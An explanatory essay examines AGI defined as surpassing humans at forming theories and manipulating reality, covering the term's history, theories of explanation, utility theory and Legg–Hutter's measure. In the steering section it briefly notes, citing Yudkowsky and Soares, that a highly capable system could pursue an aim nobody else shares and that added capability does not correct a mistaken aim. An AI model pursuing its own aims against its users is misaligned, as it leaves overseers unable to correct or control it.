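# Artificial general intelligence as a system that surpasses humans at forming theories and manipulating reality

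## What does this definition of AGI say, and where does it come from?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an artificial intelligence (AI) system that is competent across many domains, unlike narrow AI, which does one thing or a few. One of its many definitions is a system that surpasses humans at both forming theories and manipulating reality, across domains. A theory here is a general account that explains observations and supports predictions about cases nobody has seen yet. Manipulating reality means bringing the world into a chosen state through software, other people, organisations or physical tools.

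A system needs both abilities to qualify as an AGI under this definition. A program that produced better physics than any physicist but could not get an experiment built would not qualify, nor would one that ran a factory superbly on habits it could not carry over to a new kind of factory. In practice, the two abilities may be hard to separate. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares explain in *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, a web supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that predicting the physical world sometimes requires new theories of physics, which require experiments, which in turn require planning and changing plans halfway through.

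Generality is a further condition, independent of how good a system is. The science writer George Musser notes in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (2026) that a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models (the programs behind chatbots) were general but barely articulate. Bundling narrow programs together does not make a system general. In *What is AGI?* (2013), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit, described a hypothetical bundle called a "Kludge AI", which would be superhuman at a few tasks, terrible at most, and might not be able to apply what it learned in one domain to another. A general system does not have to be able to do everything. The AGI researcher Pei Wang, in the online introduction *Artificial General Intelligence* (2007), requires only the potential to solve any problem in any domain, "given proper experience".

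Many definitions of AGI cover only cognitive tasks. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell pointed out on the radio programme Science Friday that this limit excludes work such as plumbing and roofing. A definition based on manipulating reality doesn't have this limit, but it doesn't necessarily require an AGI to have a body, since people exert much of their influence on the world by writing, paying, persuading and giving instructions.

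### What "surpasses humans" could mean

It is harder to define what counts as surpassing humans. Humans differ so much at any given kind of mental work that no single "human level" exists, as Anthony Aguirre argues in *What are AGI and superintelligence?*, a chapter of the essay *Keep the Future Human*. The comparison could be with a typical adult, the best expert in each field, or humanity working together.

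A typical adult often forms small theories, such as why the car won't start or why a colleague has gone quiet, but hardly anyone produces a new scientific theory. The same adult can hold down a job or organise a house move, but has never run a company. So a system could surpass the typical adult at both forming theories and manipulating reality without producing a single theory useful to scientists. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) uses "AGI" for roughly this level, the median human on most cognitive tasks, and *A Definition of AGI* (2025) sets the bar a little higher, at a well-educated adult. Researchers can at least test for this level of ability. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a Google DeepMind paper, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) propose giving the same tasks to an AI system and to a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. They would then calculate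 the share of those people the system outperforms on each of ten mental faculties, including reasoning, memory and social cognition.

To surpass the best expert in each field, a system would have to form better theories than the leading physicists and linguists, negotiate better than the best diplomats and build better than the best engineers. No human comes near this. Aguirre calls such a system "full" AGI and likens it to the pooled intelligence of a large group of top experts. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, made a similar distinction in December 2025, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"*. Legg's "minimal AGI" handles the cognitive tasks that most people can do, while "full AGI" also covers exceptional feats such as developing new scientific theories. Percentiles are of limited use at this level, since a sample of a thousand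 adults probably contains no leading physicist. Burnell and colleagues would want further scrutiny even of a system in the 99th percentile on all ten faculties, because no practical sample captures the full range of human ability.

Humanity working together is much harder to surpass than any individual. Groups can know things that no member knows. Yudkowsky and Soares observe that the stock market predicts short-term share prices far better than any individual does across a wide range of companies. A system that surpassed humans in this sense would have to form better theories than science as a whole, with its laboratories, journals and mutual criticism. It would also have to get its way against states and companies acting together. Aguirre reserves the word "superintelligence" for performance beyond collective human expertise.

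The expert reading seems the most natural in ordinary usage. People said that computers had surpassed humans at chess when a program beat the world champion, although programs had been beating typical adults for decades. Under the typical-adult reading, the requirement to surpass humans at forming theories also adds almost nothing to the definition. Still, many published claims about AGI use this lower standard, so readers can learn little from an announcement that AGI has arrived unless its author states which standard it uses.

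Whether an AI system surpasses humans also depends on whether speed counts. Ben Goertzel, another AGI researcher, told Musser that OpenAI's Astra model, which came out in September 2026, did nothing he couldn't do alone, but did it faster. That would make Astra at best his equal in the quality of a single result, but well ahead of him in output per week. Tools also complicate the comparison. Burnell and colleagues recommend testing an AI system as a whole, including any tools its makers have built in, and concede that this resembles calling a person more intelligent for having a calculator. To correct for this, they recommend giving the humans in the comparison the same access to tools.

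### The history of the term

The goal of building AGI is older than the term. The 1955 proposal for the Dartmouth summer project, which introduced the phrase "artificial intelligence", already described machines that would "form abstractions and concepts" and solve problems then reserved for humans (quoted in the timeline *Evolving definitions of powerful AI*). According to the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026), many in the young field predicted human-level machine intelligence within 20 years. They were wrong, and by Wang's account mainstream AI drifted in the 1970s and 1980s towards solutions built for particular domains.

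Mark Gubrud, then at the University of Maryland, made the first known use of "artificial general intelligence" in *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997), a paper about arms races. The term referred to systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", reason with general knowledge, and could stand in for a human in essentially any phase of industrial or military operations. Gubrud's examples were mostly of action: running a mine or a factory, piloting an aeroplane, planning a battle. Gubrud also argued that merely to reproduce human intelligence is "probably to surpass human capability", because a machine that reasons as well as a person doesn't tire, has direct access to databases and fast calculation, and can be copied without a 20-year education.

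AI researchers did not notice the phrase, and the field took its name from a second coinage. Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on broadly capable AI under the working title "Real AI", which Goertzel thought too controversial. Legg, who had earlier worked for Goertzel, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel, in *Who coined the term “AGI”?* (2011), dates this to "2002 or so"; Burnell and colleagues, including Legg, say 2001. The existing term "strong AI" did not suit the editors because it unfairly implied that everyone else's programs, including the chess machine Deep Blue, were weak, and because philosophers already used it for a claim about minds. "General intelligence" also had the advantage of recalling the g factor, the common component of mental ability that IQ tests supposedly measure.

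The book, which appeared in the mid-2000s, described AGI as AI with a reasonable degree of self-understanding and autonomous self-control. Such a system could solve varied complex problems in varied contexts, and learn to solve new problems that it didn't know about when it was created. This definition doesn't compare the system with humans. The editors wanted a name for work on general systems as opposed to task-specific ones, and treated comparison with people as a separate question. Around 40 researchers met for a workshop in 2006, and conferences followed from 2008 and a journal from 2009. In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*, Joanna Bryson, who was working in AI at the time, calls the label "a pejorative" that cast researchers with narrower aims as unserious, although some of their work, such as teaching computers to play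 games, later helped the whole field.

Superhuman ability became a common requirement for AGI only later. Musser finds that the idea of generality has recently merged with that of superhuman intelligence. More evidence does not settle disagreements over definitions. In 2023, a research team reported "sparks" of AGI in an early frontier model. According to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), the two sides of the debate largely agreed about what the model did but disagreed about whether that counted as general intelligence.

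The definition of AGI as surpassing humans at forming theories and manipulating reality doesn't come from any particular author, but it closely resembles ideas from several. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) measure intelligence by an agent's ability to achieve goals across a wide range of environments, which is close to manipulating reality. The physicist David Deutsch treats creating new explanations as central to intelligence, which corresponds to forming theories. Yudkowsky and Soares describe similar abilities as prediction and steering, though a system can predict accurately without any explicit theory of why things happen.

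### Superintelligence and consciousness

A superintelligence is a system far better than the best humans at practically every intellectual task. Forming theories and manipulating reality across domains already covers much of what intellect is for, so an AGI in the present sense differs from a superintelligence mainly in how far it surpasses humans. *Superintelligent* (Yudkowsky, 2016) grades performance within a single domain. A par-human system performs about as well as most people, a weakly superhuman one beats all humans most of the time and most humans all of the time, and a strongly superhuman one beats everybody by a significant margin. A superintelligence must be strongly superhuman in every cognitive domain, except where perfect play is possible and nobody can do better, as in noughts and crosses. A system that was weakly superhuman at theorising and at acting could therefore be an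 AGI without being a superintelligence.

Writers often ignore the gap between the two terms. *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, from Marine Corps University, treats them as synonyms. *From AGI to ASI* separates them but places AGI at the level of the median human, so a system that outdid experts at theory and action would be well past AGI on its scale. If "surpasses humans" means surpassing all of humanity together, the distinction mostly disappears.

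The definition does not require consciousness, in the sense of subjective experience. Observers could establish both abilities by examining a system's theories and the results of its actions, without deciding whether it feels anything. Gubrud wrote in 1997 that such systems did not have to be "conscious", and *Levels of AGI*, a summary of a framework by Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, does not require either consciousness or sentience. Some of the confusion about consciousness comes from the term "strong AI". The philosopher John Searle used it in 1980 for the thesis, which he rejected, that a suitably programmed computer literally has a mind. The futurist Ray Kurzweil later used it for machine intelligence with the full human range. A critic can still argue that nothing forms real theories without being conscious. That would be a claim about what it takes to meet the definition,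 and someone who denies it can consistently expect an AGI without subjective experience.

### The vocabulary of present AI

The systems at the centre of the AGI debate are built from models, which here means neural networks. A neural network is a very large set of adjustable numbers, with fixed rules for using them to turn an input into an output. A training procedure adjusts the numbers step by step to improve the outputs. A large language model (LLM) is a model that learns to predict text, usually with further training to follow instructions, reason and act.

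In pretraining, the first stage, the model receives enormous quantities of text and, at each point, assigns a probability to every possible next word (strictly, word fragment). The training procedure then calculates a penalty of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the word that actually came next. The penalty is about 0.22 if *p* was 80 per cent and about 4.6 if it was 1 per cent. The procedure shifts the model's numbers slightly in the direction that would have lowered the penalty, and repeats this an immense number of times. Yudkowsky and Soares explain that if the score were just the probability given to the right answer, the model would do best by always assigning complete certainty to its top guess. With the logarithmic penalty, it does best by giving probabilities that reflect its actual uncertainty. Musser notes that predicting the next word takes considerable knowledge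 of the world as well as grammar.

In reinforcement learning, a model tries something, a person or a program scores the result, and training makes behaviour that scored well more likely. Legg and Hutter compare this with testing animals, where an experimenter cannot explain the task and so guides the animal by rewarding it with food. In language models, this stage usually comes after pretraining.

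An agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps, taking actions and reacting to their results. A language model can work as an agent when developers connect it to software, called a harness, that gives it observations, stores its memory and carries out the actions it chooses, such as running a program or sending a message. The same model can do much better in one harness than in another.

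A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets researchers compare systems with one another and sometimes with people. If the answers were in the training data, a high score may reflect memory more than ability, so Burnell and colleagues want private tasks that no system has seen. Benchmarks also become less useful as systems improve. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) records a gain of 30 percentage points in one year on Humanity's Last Exam, a test designed to be hard for AI. Tests meant to stay difficult for years now saturate within months, which means the leading systems score so close to the top of the scale that researchers can no longer use the scores to tell them apart.

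## What counts as forming a theory?

Whether high benchmark scores show that a system forms theories depends on what a theory is, and there are two rival accounts. On the predictive account, a theory is whatever predicts and compresses data best. On the explanatory account, held by the philosopher Karl Popper and by Deutsch, a theory is a guessed explanation that has so far survived criticism, and no procedure can extract it from data.

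Astronomy is a good test case because people have predicted the positions of the planets in three different ways. Ancient astronomers recorded positions in tables, looked for cycles and projected them forward. In the early 17th century Johannes Kepler replaced the tables with three laws. Each planet moves in an ellipse with the sun at one focus, the line from the sun to the planet sweeps out equal areas in equal times, and the square of a planet's year is proportional to the cube of its average distance from the sun. Mars, for example, is on average 1.524 times as far from the sun as Earth. The cube of 1.524 is 3.54, the square root of 3.54 is 1.88, and Mars takes 1.88 Earth years to orbit the sun. In 1687 Isaac Newton derived these laws from general laws of motion and a single force, gravity, which pulls any two bodies together in proportion to the product of their masses and in inverse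 proportion to the square of the distance between them.

### Theories as prediction and compression

The predictive account can score predictions with the same logarithmic penalty that developers use in pretraining. A simpler reward, equal to the probability a forecaster gave to whatever turns out to be true, would encourage forecasters to overstate their confidence. If a forecaster believes there is an 80 per cent chance that the sky is blue, an honest forecast earns 0.8 when it is blue and 0.2 when it isn't, which averages 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. Claiming to be certain of blue earns 1 or 0, which averages 0.8. The example comes from the web supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, which gives the honest average as 0.64 because it omits the 0.2 × 0.2 term.

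Under the logarithmic penalty, −ln *p*, an honest forecaster who states 80 per cent has an average penalty of 0.50. The average rises to 0.54 for one who claims 90 per cent and 0.93 for one who claims 99 per cent, while one who claims certainty receives an infinite penalty on the first grey day. The average penalty for stating a probability *q* is −0.8 ln *q* − 0.2 ln(1 − *q*), which is lowest when *q* is 0.8. Some other formulas also favour honesty, but only the logarithm gives the same total however one divides the question. For example, if the forecaster also gives dry ground a 90 per cent chance under a blue sky, then "blue and dry" has a probability of 0.72, and −ln 0.72 equals −ln 0.8 − ln 0.9.

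The same quantity measures compression. With a suitable code, an outcome of probability *p* takes about −log₂ *p* bits to store, so under the honest forecaster's probabilities a blue sky takes 0.32 bits and any other sky takes 2.32. Adding these up over a data set gives the length of the compressed file. A table of planetary positions grows every night. Kepler's laws replace it with six numbers for each planet and a small correction for each observation. Newton's theory makes those corrections smaller, because it accounts for the planets pulling one another slightly off their ellipses, and it also covers moons, comets, tides and falling apples. Its advantage on this measure depends on the breadth and precision of the data, so for a single planet tracked crudely it compresses the data hardly any better than Kepler's laws do.

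In the 1960s the American mathematician Ray Solomonoff turned this idea into a general method of prediction, now known as Solomonoff induction. It considers every computer program whose output begins with the data observed so far. A program *n* bits long gets a weight of 2⁻ⁿ, so each extra bit halves the weight. The probability of the next observation is the share of the total weight held by programs that output it. For example, one program always computes the position of Mars from Kepler's laws, while another does so until next Tuesday and then gives a different position. Both fit all past observations, but if the exception takes 20 more bits to write, the second program gets about a millionth of the weight of the first.

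Solomonoff proved that if some computable process generates the data, the method's total error stays below a limit that depends on the length of the shortest program for that process. A simple process therefore takes little data to learn. Nobody can run the method, because no program can work out, for every other program, whether it will ever produce the required output. There are also too many programs to test, with about 10³⁰¹ of 1,000 bits alone. Program length also depends on the choice of programming language. This makes little difference with plenty of data, but with very little data it can determine which hypothesis ranks highest.

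A false theory can also predict well. *Can AI Follow in Einstein's Footsteps?* (Shalyt, Regev and colleagues, 2026) points out that Euclid and Ptolemy described the behaviour of light with some numerical success but were wrong about how vision works. A defender of the predictive account can reply that such theories eventually fail on other data. That is probably true, but it can't guide a scientist who doesn't have that data yet.

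### Theories as explanations

Popper started from the problem of induction. However often the sun has risen, it doesn't follow logically that it will rise tomorrow, and philosophers had long looked for some other kind of reasoning to justify the conclusion. Deutsch told Joe Walker, in *Against Bayesianism*, that Popper's solution was to do without justification. Anybody may propose a theory on any grounds. Scientists then criticise it, and drop it if the criticism succeeds. Deutsch's main addition, as he put it on the investor Naval Ravikant's podcast, is that the purpose of science is explanation, and that Popper didn't concentrate on this enough.

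Deutsch (2015), in *The Logic of Experimental Tests, Particularly of Everettian Quantum Theory*, describes an explanation as an account of what exists, how it behaves and why we therefore observe what we do. A theory's predictions are among its consequences, not the theory itself. An explanation is bad to the extent that it fails to account for what it is about, conflicts with other good explanations, or could easily be adapted to account for anything. Scientists reject most conceivable theories on these grounds without doing an experiment. A failed prediction alone doesn't refute a theory. When neutrinos appeared to travel faster than light, nobody came up with a good alternative to relativity, and the best explanation turned out to be a badly attached optical cable.

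Deutsch puts the most stress on the last of the three faults, being easy to vary. A good explanation, he says, is "hard to vary". In his talk *A new way to explain explanation*, he compares two explanations of winter. In the Greek myth, the goddess Persephone must return to the underworld each year, and the grief of her mother Demeter makes the Earth cold. The myth was testable, since it implied winter everywhere at once. But Greeks who heard about the Australian summer could have added that Demeter drives the heat into the other hemisphere. The modern explanation is that the Earth's axis is tilted, so each hemisphere leans towards the sun for half the year. If the seasons had turned out to be the same in both hemispheres, no small change could have saved this explanation.

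Newton's gravitation is hard to vary in the same way. If the force weakened with the 2.1 power of distance instead of the square, the long axis of a nearly circular orbit would rotate by almost 20 degrees on every revolution, which no planet's orbit does. The older method of building orbits from circles upon circles is easy to vary, because an astronomer can match almost any path by adding more circles.

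The predictive account can explain part of this. A theory that would fit anything spreads its probability over many possible observations, so it gives little to the one that occurs and gets a poor logarithmic score. According to Mindscape's *Simon DeDeo on How Explanations Work and Why They Sometimes Fail*, DeDeo and Zachary Wojtowicz have proposed a way to link explanatory values such as simplicity to specific expressions in Bayesian reasoning, in which people revise the probabilities of hypotheses as evidence arrives. Shortness alone is not enough on either account. "Everyone always acts in their own interest" is short, but it is compatible with any behaviour, so it doesn't predict any particular one.

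Deutsch rejects any such merger because he denies that theories have probabilities. He relies partly on a proof that Popper and David Miller published in the 1980s. Suppose a theory has a 50 per cent chance of being true and implies that Mars will be in a certain patch of sky every night. If the theory is false, Mars has a 50 per cent chance of being there on any given night. The chance of seeing it there tonight is then 75 per cent, and seeing it raises the theory's probability to 67 per cent. Popper and Miller took the part of the theory that goes beyond the evidence to be the claim "if Mars is there tonight, the theory is true". Seeing Mars there lowers the probability of that claim from 75 per cent to 67 per cent.

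The mathematics is right, but it doesn't show that evidence never supports claims that go beyond it. Tonight's evidence raises the probability that Mars will be there *tomorrow* from 75 to 83 per cent, even though that claim goes beyond the evidence.

A better objection, which Deutsch (2019) makes in *Beyond Reward and Punishment*, is that Bayesian updating can adjust existing guesses or choose among them but cannot produce a new one. Solomonoff induction avoids this by starting with every possible program, but that makes it impossible to run. A practical system has to search a tiny part of that space, and whoever limits the search may exclude the answer. In Walker's *David Deutsch & Steven Pinker (First Ever Public Dialogue)*, Deutsch gives the example of someone in 1900 asking what knowledge would be needed to generate plentiful electricity in 2000. Nobody would have mentioned the properties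 of uranium, and a machine unable to think about uranium could never have invented nuclear power.

Defenders of the predictive account can answer that conjecture is a kind of search that a program could carry out by generating and testing hypotheses. Deutsch agrees that seeking understanding is a search in an abstract sense, but says it has no fixed objective, because thinkers revise their aims as they go. Neither side has a method for finding good hypotheses quickly. *Applying Deutsch’s concept of good explanations to artificial intelligence and neuroscience* (2020) describes generating hard-to-vary explanations as a key challenge on the way to AGI.

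### Deutsch's view of tests for AGI

If theories are explanations, it is hard to tell from a system's output whether it has formed one. Deutsch holds that no behavioural test can detect AGI. According to the essay *AGI and the beginning of infinity*, this is because an observer cannot tell how much of the knowledge in the output was already in the input. A language model does not form a theory just by stating Newton's law of gravitation, since the law appears many times in its training data. In *Beyond Reward and Punishment*, Deutsch adds that an AGI, unlike every existing program, would have no fixed criterion of successful output to test against. The Turing test, in which a judge converses with a program and tries to tell it from a person, requires a judge who can already think. Yet Deutsch also expects that "we'll know an AGI when we see one".

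Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, challenged this position in a public conversation on 24 September 2025. In a question quoted in Windows Central's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says GPT-8 will be true AGI*, he asked Deutsch to imagine that a future model, GPT-8, worked out quantum gravity, the missing theory that would reconcile gravity with quantum mechanics, and could tell the story of how it did so, which problems it had been thinking about and why it chose to work on them. Asked whether that would make GPT-8 an AGI, Deutsch replied "I think it would, yes", according to SlashGear's *OpenAI CEO Questions Whether This Is The Ultimate Test For True AGI*.

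Nobody knows the theory of quantum gravity, so if a model produced it, there would be little reason to suspect that the model had copied it from its training data. There would also be no known answer to mark the model against. The model's story of its discovery matters to Deutsch because he thinks people recognise one another as general intelligences through such stories. The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story* quotes him describing human thinking as primarily a matter of choosing motivations. But a language model can write a convincing account of a discovery whether or not the account is true, so the story would be good evidence only if it matched records of the model's work. Windows Central also objects that a model could solve quantum gravity without being good at much else. Under a definition that requires generality,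 one theory would indeed not be enough.

### Deduction, induction and abduction

The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce divided reasoning into three kinds, and AI researchers still use the division to describe what a machine would need to form theories. One kind, deduction, derives what must be true if the premises are true. For example, a planet in a circular orbit of radius *r* and period *T* accelerates towards the sun at 4π²*r*/*T*². In Newton's theory, gravity supplies an acceleration of *GM*/*r*², where *M* is the sun's mass and *G* is a constant. Setting the two equal gives *T*² = 4π²*r*³/*GM*, which is Kepler's third law. The derivation also shows that the constant in the law depends on the mass of the central body, which Kepler did not have in his version. The moons of Jupiter therefore obey the same law with a different constant.

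Induction means inferring a general rule from cases, or checking a rule against further cases. For example, someone reasons inductively when they find that six planets obey Kepler's third law and expect a seventh to obey it.

Abduction is inference from a surprising observation to a hypothesis that would explain it. The conclusion is only that there is reason to suspect the hypothesis is true. In the 19th century, astronomers found that Uranus was straying from its predicted path. Urbain Le Verrier saw that an unknown planet further out would account for this and calculated where it should be. In 1846, observers in Berlin found Neptune very close to that position. Le Verrier later reasoned the same way from a small discrepancy in Mercury's orbit to a planet nearer the sun, but no such planet exists. Albert Einstein's general theory of relativity, which treats gravity as the curvature of space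 and time, eventually accounted for the discrepancy.

Abduction is close to what Popper and Deutsch call conjecture, although Peirce thought a hypothesis earns some initial credit by explaining a surprising fact, and Deutsch thinks it earns none. Kepler's work combined all three kinds of reasoning. He had to guess at a shape for the orbit of Mars, because Tycho Brahe's measurements did not supply one. He then calculated the positions that would follow from each guess and rejected guesses that did not fit the measurements. He abandoned one promising model over an error of eight arcminutes, about a quarter of the width of the full moon.

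Shalyt and colleagues, physicists at the Technion and MIT, think current AI systems are excellent at induction and increasingly capable at deduction, but fall short at abduction from abstract principles. They note that Einstein looked for a theory that satisfied certain principles of symmetry and only then turned to observations, rather than building general relativity from data about Mercury. The AI researcher Tom Zahavy claims that language models cannot perform abduction at all.

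### New solutions, new laws and new frameworks

Shalyt and colleagues sort discoveries in physics into three rough categories, which show how much a discovery adds to existing theory.

| Category | What is new | Planetary example | AI example |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A solution, prediction or device | A table of future positions | Prediction of protein structures and weather |
| B | An equation or law | Kepler's laws | A formula for the concentration of dark matter |
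| C | A mathematical framework or principle | Newton's calculus and laws of motion | None, as of July 2026 |

Newton's achievement belongs in Category C because of the mathematics that allowed physicists to derive orbits, tides and the paths of comets from one law. The law of gravitation on its own is a single equation and might seem to belong in Category B. The boundaries between categories are loose. General relativity belongs in Category C, while the first description of a black hole was technically a solution of its equations, and so closer to Category A, but it still changed how physicists understood the theory. *Inductive Models for Artificial Intelligence Systems are Insufficient without Good Explanations* (2024) uses the same case to show how far explanations reach, since general relativity predicted black holes before anybody had observed one.

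Computers made Category B discoveries early on. In the 1970s, the program BACON rediscovered Kepler's third law from the planets' distances *D* and periods *P*. It tried *D*/*P*, then *D*²/*P*, then *D*³/*P*², and stopped there because the result was the same for every planet. But its designers had already chosen which two quantities it would compare. Shalyt and colleagues observe that the best-known AI successes in science have since moved towards Category A, with neural networks that predict extremely well but contain no explicit law. In their view, new ideas are easy to generate, but the judgement to pick out the few worth years of work is scarce.

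Under the explanatory account, a Category A system does not form theories, however accurate it is. That may be too strict for some subjects. As Shalyt and colleagues acknowledge, simple laws tend to exist where a system's large-scale behaviour does not depend much on its small-scale details. Where it does, as in much of chemistry and biology, there may be no compact theory to find, and accurate prediction without explanation may be the best that any human or machine can do.

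### What each account expects when data are scarce

When data is abundant, the two accounts often lead to the same choice of theory. They can differ when data is scarce, and according to Shalyt and colleagues, the deepest advances in physics often begin with little data.

The predictive account can sometimes accommodate scarce data. In 1801 the astronomer Giuseppe Piazzi followed a new object, Ceres, for 41 days before it disappeared into the sun's glare. Ceres takes 4.6 years to orbit the sun, so nobody could have found a cycle in the observations. Carl Friedrich Gauss calculated its orbit by assuming that it obeyed Kepler's laws, and astronomers found it again within the year. Those laws were a compact theory that earlier astronomers had drawn from abundant data on other planets, and they made up for the shortage of data on Ceres.

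The discrepancy in Mercury's orbit, 43 arcseconds per century, is a harder case. In 1894 the astronomer Asaph Hall showed that Newton's theory would fit if gravity weakened with distance to the power of 2.00000016 instead of 2. That change takes perhaps 25 extra bits, while the equations of general relativity would probably take many more. Given only the data about the planets, a method that favoured the shortest program might well have chosen Hall's correction. By Deutsch's criterion the correction was a bad explanation from the start, because Hall had picked the number to fit and could just as easily have picked another. Measurements of the Moon's motion ruled it out within about ten years.

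Proponents of the predictive account propose using more kinds of data. Shalyt and colleagues stress the limits of prediction but share some of this hope. They suggest that a model might be pushed towards something like relativity if it had to use one internal representation to predict both the motion of planets and the bending of light by gravity. Researchers have begun testing a simpler version of the idea by training models on orbits and checking whether they learn Newton's law.

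On the explanatory account, more data would not supply the missing principle. Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind, has proposed testing whether a system trained only on what people knew in 1911 would arrive at general relativity. A powerful enough predictor should arrive at the theory if good theories are simply the best compression of the evidence, but if Deutsch is right, a system that only became better at prediction would produce more and more accurate corrections to Newton's theory.

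## What counts as manipulating reality?

Manipulating reality, the other ability in the definition of AGI, means bringing about chosen outcomes. Yudkowsky and Soares call this "steering" in the web supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*. It doesn't have to involve deceit. Someone who openly persuades a town council to build a bridge has manipulated reality as much as someone who tricks the council into building it. The chess program Stockfish steers better than any human, but only on a chessboard. Whatever moves a human opponent plays, the opponent's king ends up in checkmate, unless the opponent turns the program off.

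### Shared predictions and different aims

Two very good forecasters with the same information tend to make the same predictions, since there is only one reality to check them against. Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of a webcam pointed at the sky. Any program that becomes good at predicting the next picture will expect blue, grey or black and never tartan, however its makers built it. But two very good generals on opposite sides of a war work towards opposite results, so an observer has to know what each one wants before judging how well they steer events. Much of the skill of steering is still useful for any aim, just as driving lessons are useful wherever the driver wants to go.

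Predictions converge only as far as the evidence allows, as the rivalry between Hall's law of gravity and general relativity showed.

The definition doesn't specify who chooses the state of the world that the system tries to bring about. A system could qualify as an AGI whether it superbly pursued an aim nobody else shared or did whatever its user asked. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude from this that developers can often correct a model's mistaken predictions with more data and computing power, but making a system more capable doesn't correct a mistaken aim.

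### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

Yudkowsky and Soares support the separation between predictions and aims with a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s. It concerns an agent choosing between gambles, and it assumes four conditions:

- The agent can compare any two gambles.
- Its preferences don't run in circles. If it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C.
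- If B lies between A and C in its preferences, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good to it as B.
- Mixing two gambles with the same third gamble, in the same proportion, doesn't change which of the two it prefers.

If all four conditions hold, we can give every outcome a number, its utility, so that the agent always prefers the gamble with the higher average utility. Suppose a fox prefers grapes to berries and berries to nothing. Let grapes have a utility of 1 and nothing a utility of 0. If the fox finds berries exactly as good as a 60 per cent chance of grapes, berries have a utility of 0.6. The fox should then give up the berries for a 70 per cent chance of grapes but not for a 50 per cent chance. Another fox could value berries at 0.2 and still satisfy the conditions, because the theorem doesn't require particular utilities.

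An agent that breaks the conditions can lose out by its own standards. If it prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, a trader can charge it a small fee for each swap until it is back where it started with less money. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore summarise the theorem as showing that anything that pursues some outcomes over others is either inefficient or well described by a set of probabilistic beliefs and a utility function. But von Neumann and Morgenstern took the probabilities as given. Leonard Savage later proved a theorem that derives both probabilities and utilities from an agent's choices.

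Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that no finite mind is perfectly efficient. Many people would take a certain $1 million over a gamble with an 89 per cent chance of $1 million, a 10 per cent chance of $5 million and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. Many of them would also take a 10 per cent chance of $5 million over an 11 per cent chance of $1 million, and the two choices together break the fourth condition. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) say in *General agents contain world models* that current AI agents don't satisfy such conditions either.

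The theorem also describes an agent's choices, not its internal workings, so a system that satisfied it need not have separate parts for predicting and steering. It rules out very little unless we first define what counts as an outcome. Someone who keeps paying the trader might simply enjoy trading. If outcomes are described in enough detail, any behaviour, even a rock's, maximises some utility function. Evidence that a system steers has to come from elsewhere, mainly from seeing it reach the same result despite different obstacles.

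### Legg and Hutter's measure

Legg and Hutter turned this kind of evidence into a single number. In their framework, the environment repeatedly sends the agent an observation and a reward, and the agent responds each time with an action. The environment determines what earns a reward, so it also sets the agent's aim. Any game or task fits this scheme, and the total reward in each environment can't exceed 1.

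They use the expected reward rather than the reward an agent happens to get, because luck can reward a bad decision. In one of their examples, a questioner lays out twenty $10 notes and asks of each one, "Yes or No?" Saying yes wins the note. By the thirteenth note, a sensible player always says yes, but doesn't know that the questioner will shoot anyone who says yes to that one. A less intelligent player who hasn't noticed the pattern might say no and survive.

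An agent's universal intelligence is its expected reward in every computable environment, weighted and added up:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

π is the agent, μ is an environment and V is the expected total reward. K is the environment's complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Simpler environments therefore get more weight, as simpler hypotheses do in Solomonoff induction. Here is the sum for only three environments.

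| Environment | Weight | Specialist's reward | Weaker generalist's reward | Stronger generalist's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K = 2 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| K = 4 | 0.0625 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| K = 6 | 0.0156 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| **Weighted sum** | | **0.25** | **0.197** | **0.26** |

The specialist beats the weaker generalist although it fails completely in two of the three environments. A generalist would have to score about 0.76 in each environment to match the specialist. But K depends on the reference machine, the idealised computer that runs the programs, and the choice of machine is arbitrary. On another machine, the first environment might take 6 bits and the third 2. With the same agents, the specialist's score would then drop to 0.016, while the generalists' scores would stay the same.

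Legg and Hutter answer that switching machines changes K by at most the length of a program that translates between them, and that this length is small for reasonable machines. But even small differences in K have large effects on the weights. A difference of 4 bits changes a weight by a factor of 16, and a difference of 100 bits changes it by a factor of about 10³⁰.

The weighting gives sensible results in some cases. Deep Blue scores very low because chess is only one environment, and a fairly complex one. Legg and Hutter rank it below a crude program that keeps a table of which actions have paid off, picks the best one 90 per cent of the time and otherwise acts at random. But the weighting also gives almost no weight to most settings that people care about. An environment that takes 300 bits to describe has a weight of about 5 × 10⁻⁹¹. *From AGI to ASI*, which Legg and Hutter co-wrote,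 acknowledges the criticism that average performance over all computable worlds may be the wrong measure for systems that have to work in our world. Researchers could restrict the sum to tasks of human interest, but they would then need further assumptions about which tasks those are.

### AIXI, the ideal agent

Hutter also described AIXI, the agent that gets the highest possible score. It uses Solomonoff induction to weigh every computable environment that fits its experience so far. For each course of action, it works out the average future reward across these environments. It then takes the first action of the best course, observes the result and repeats the process.

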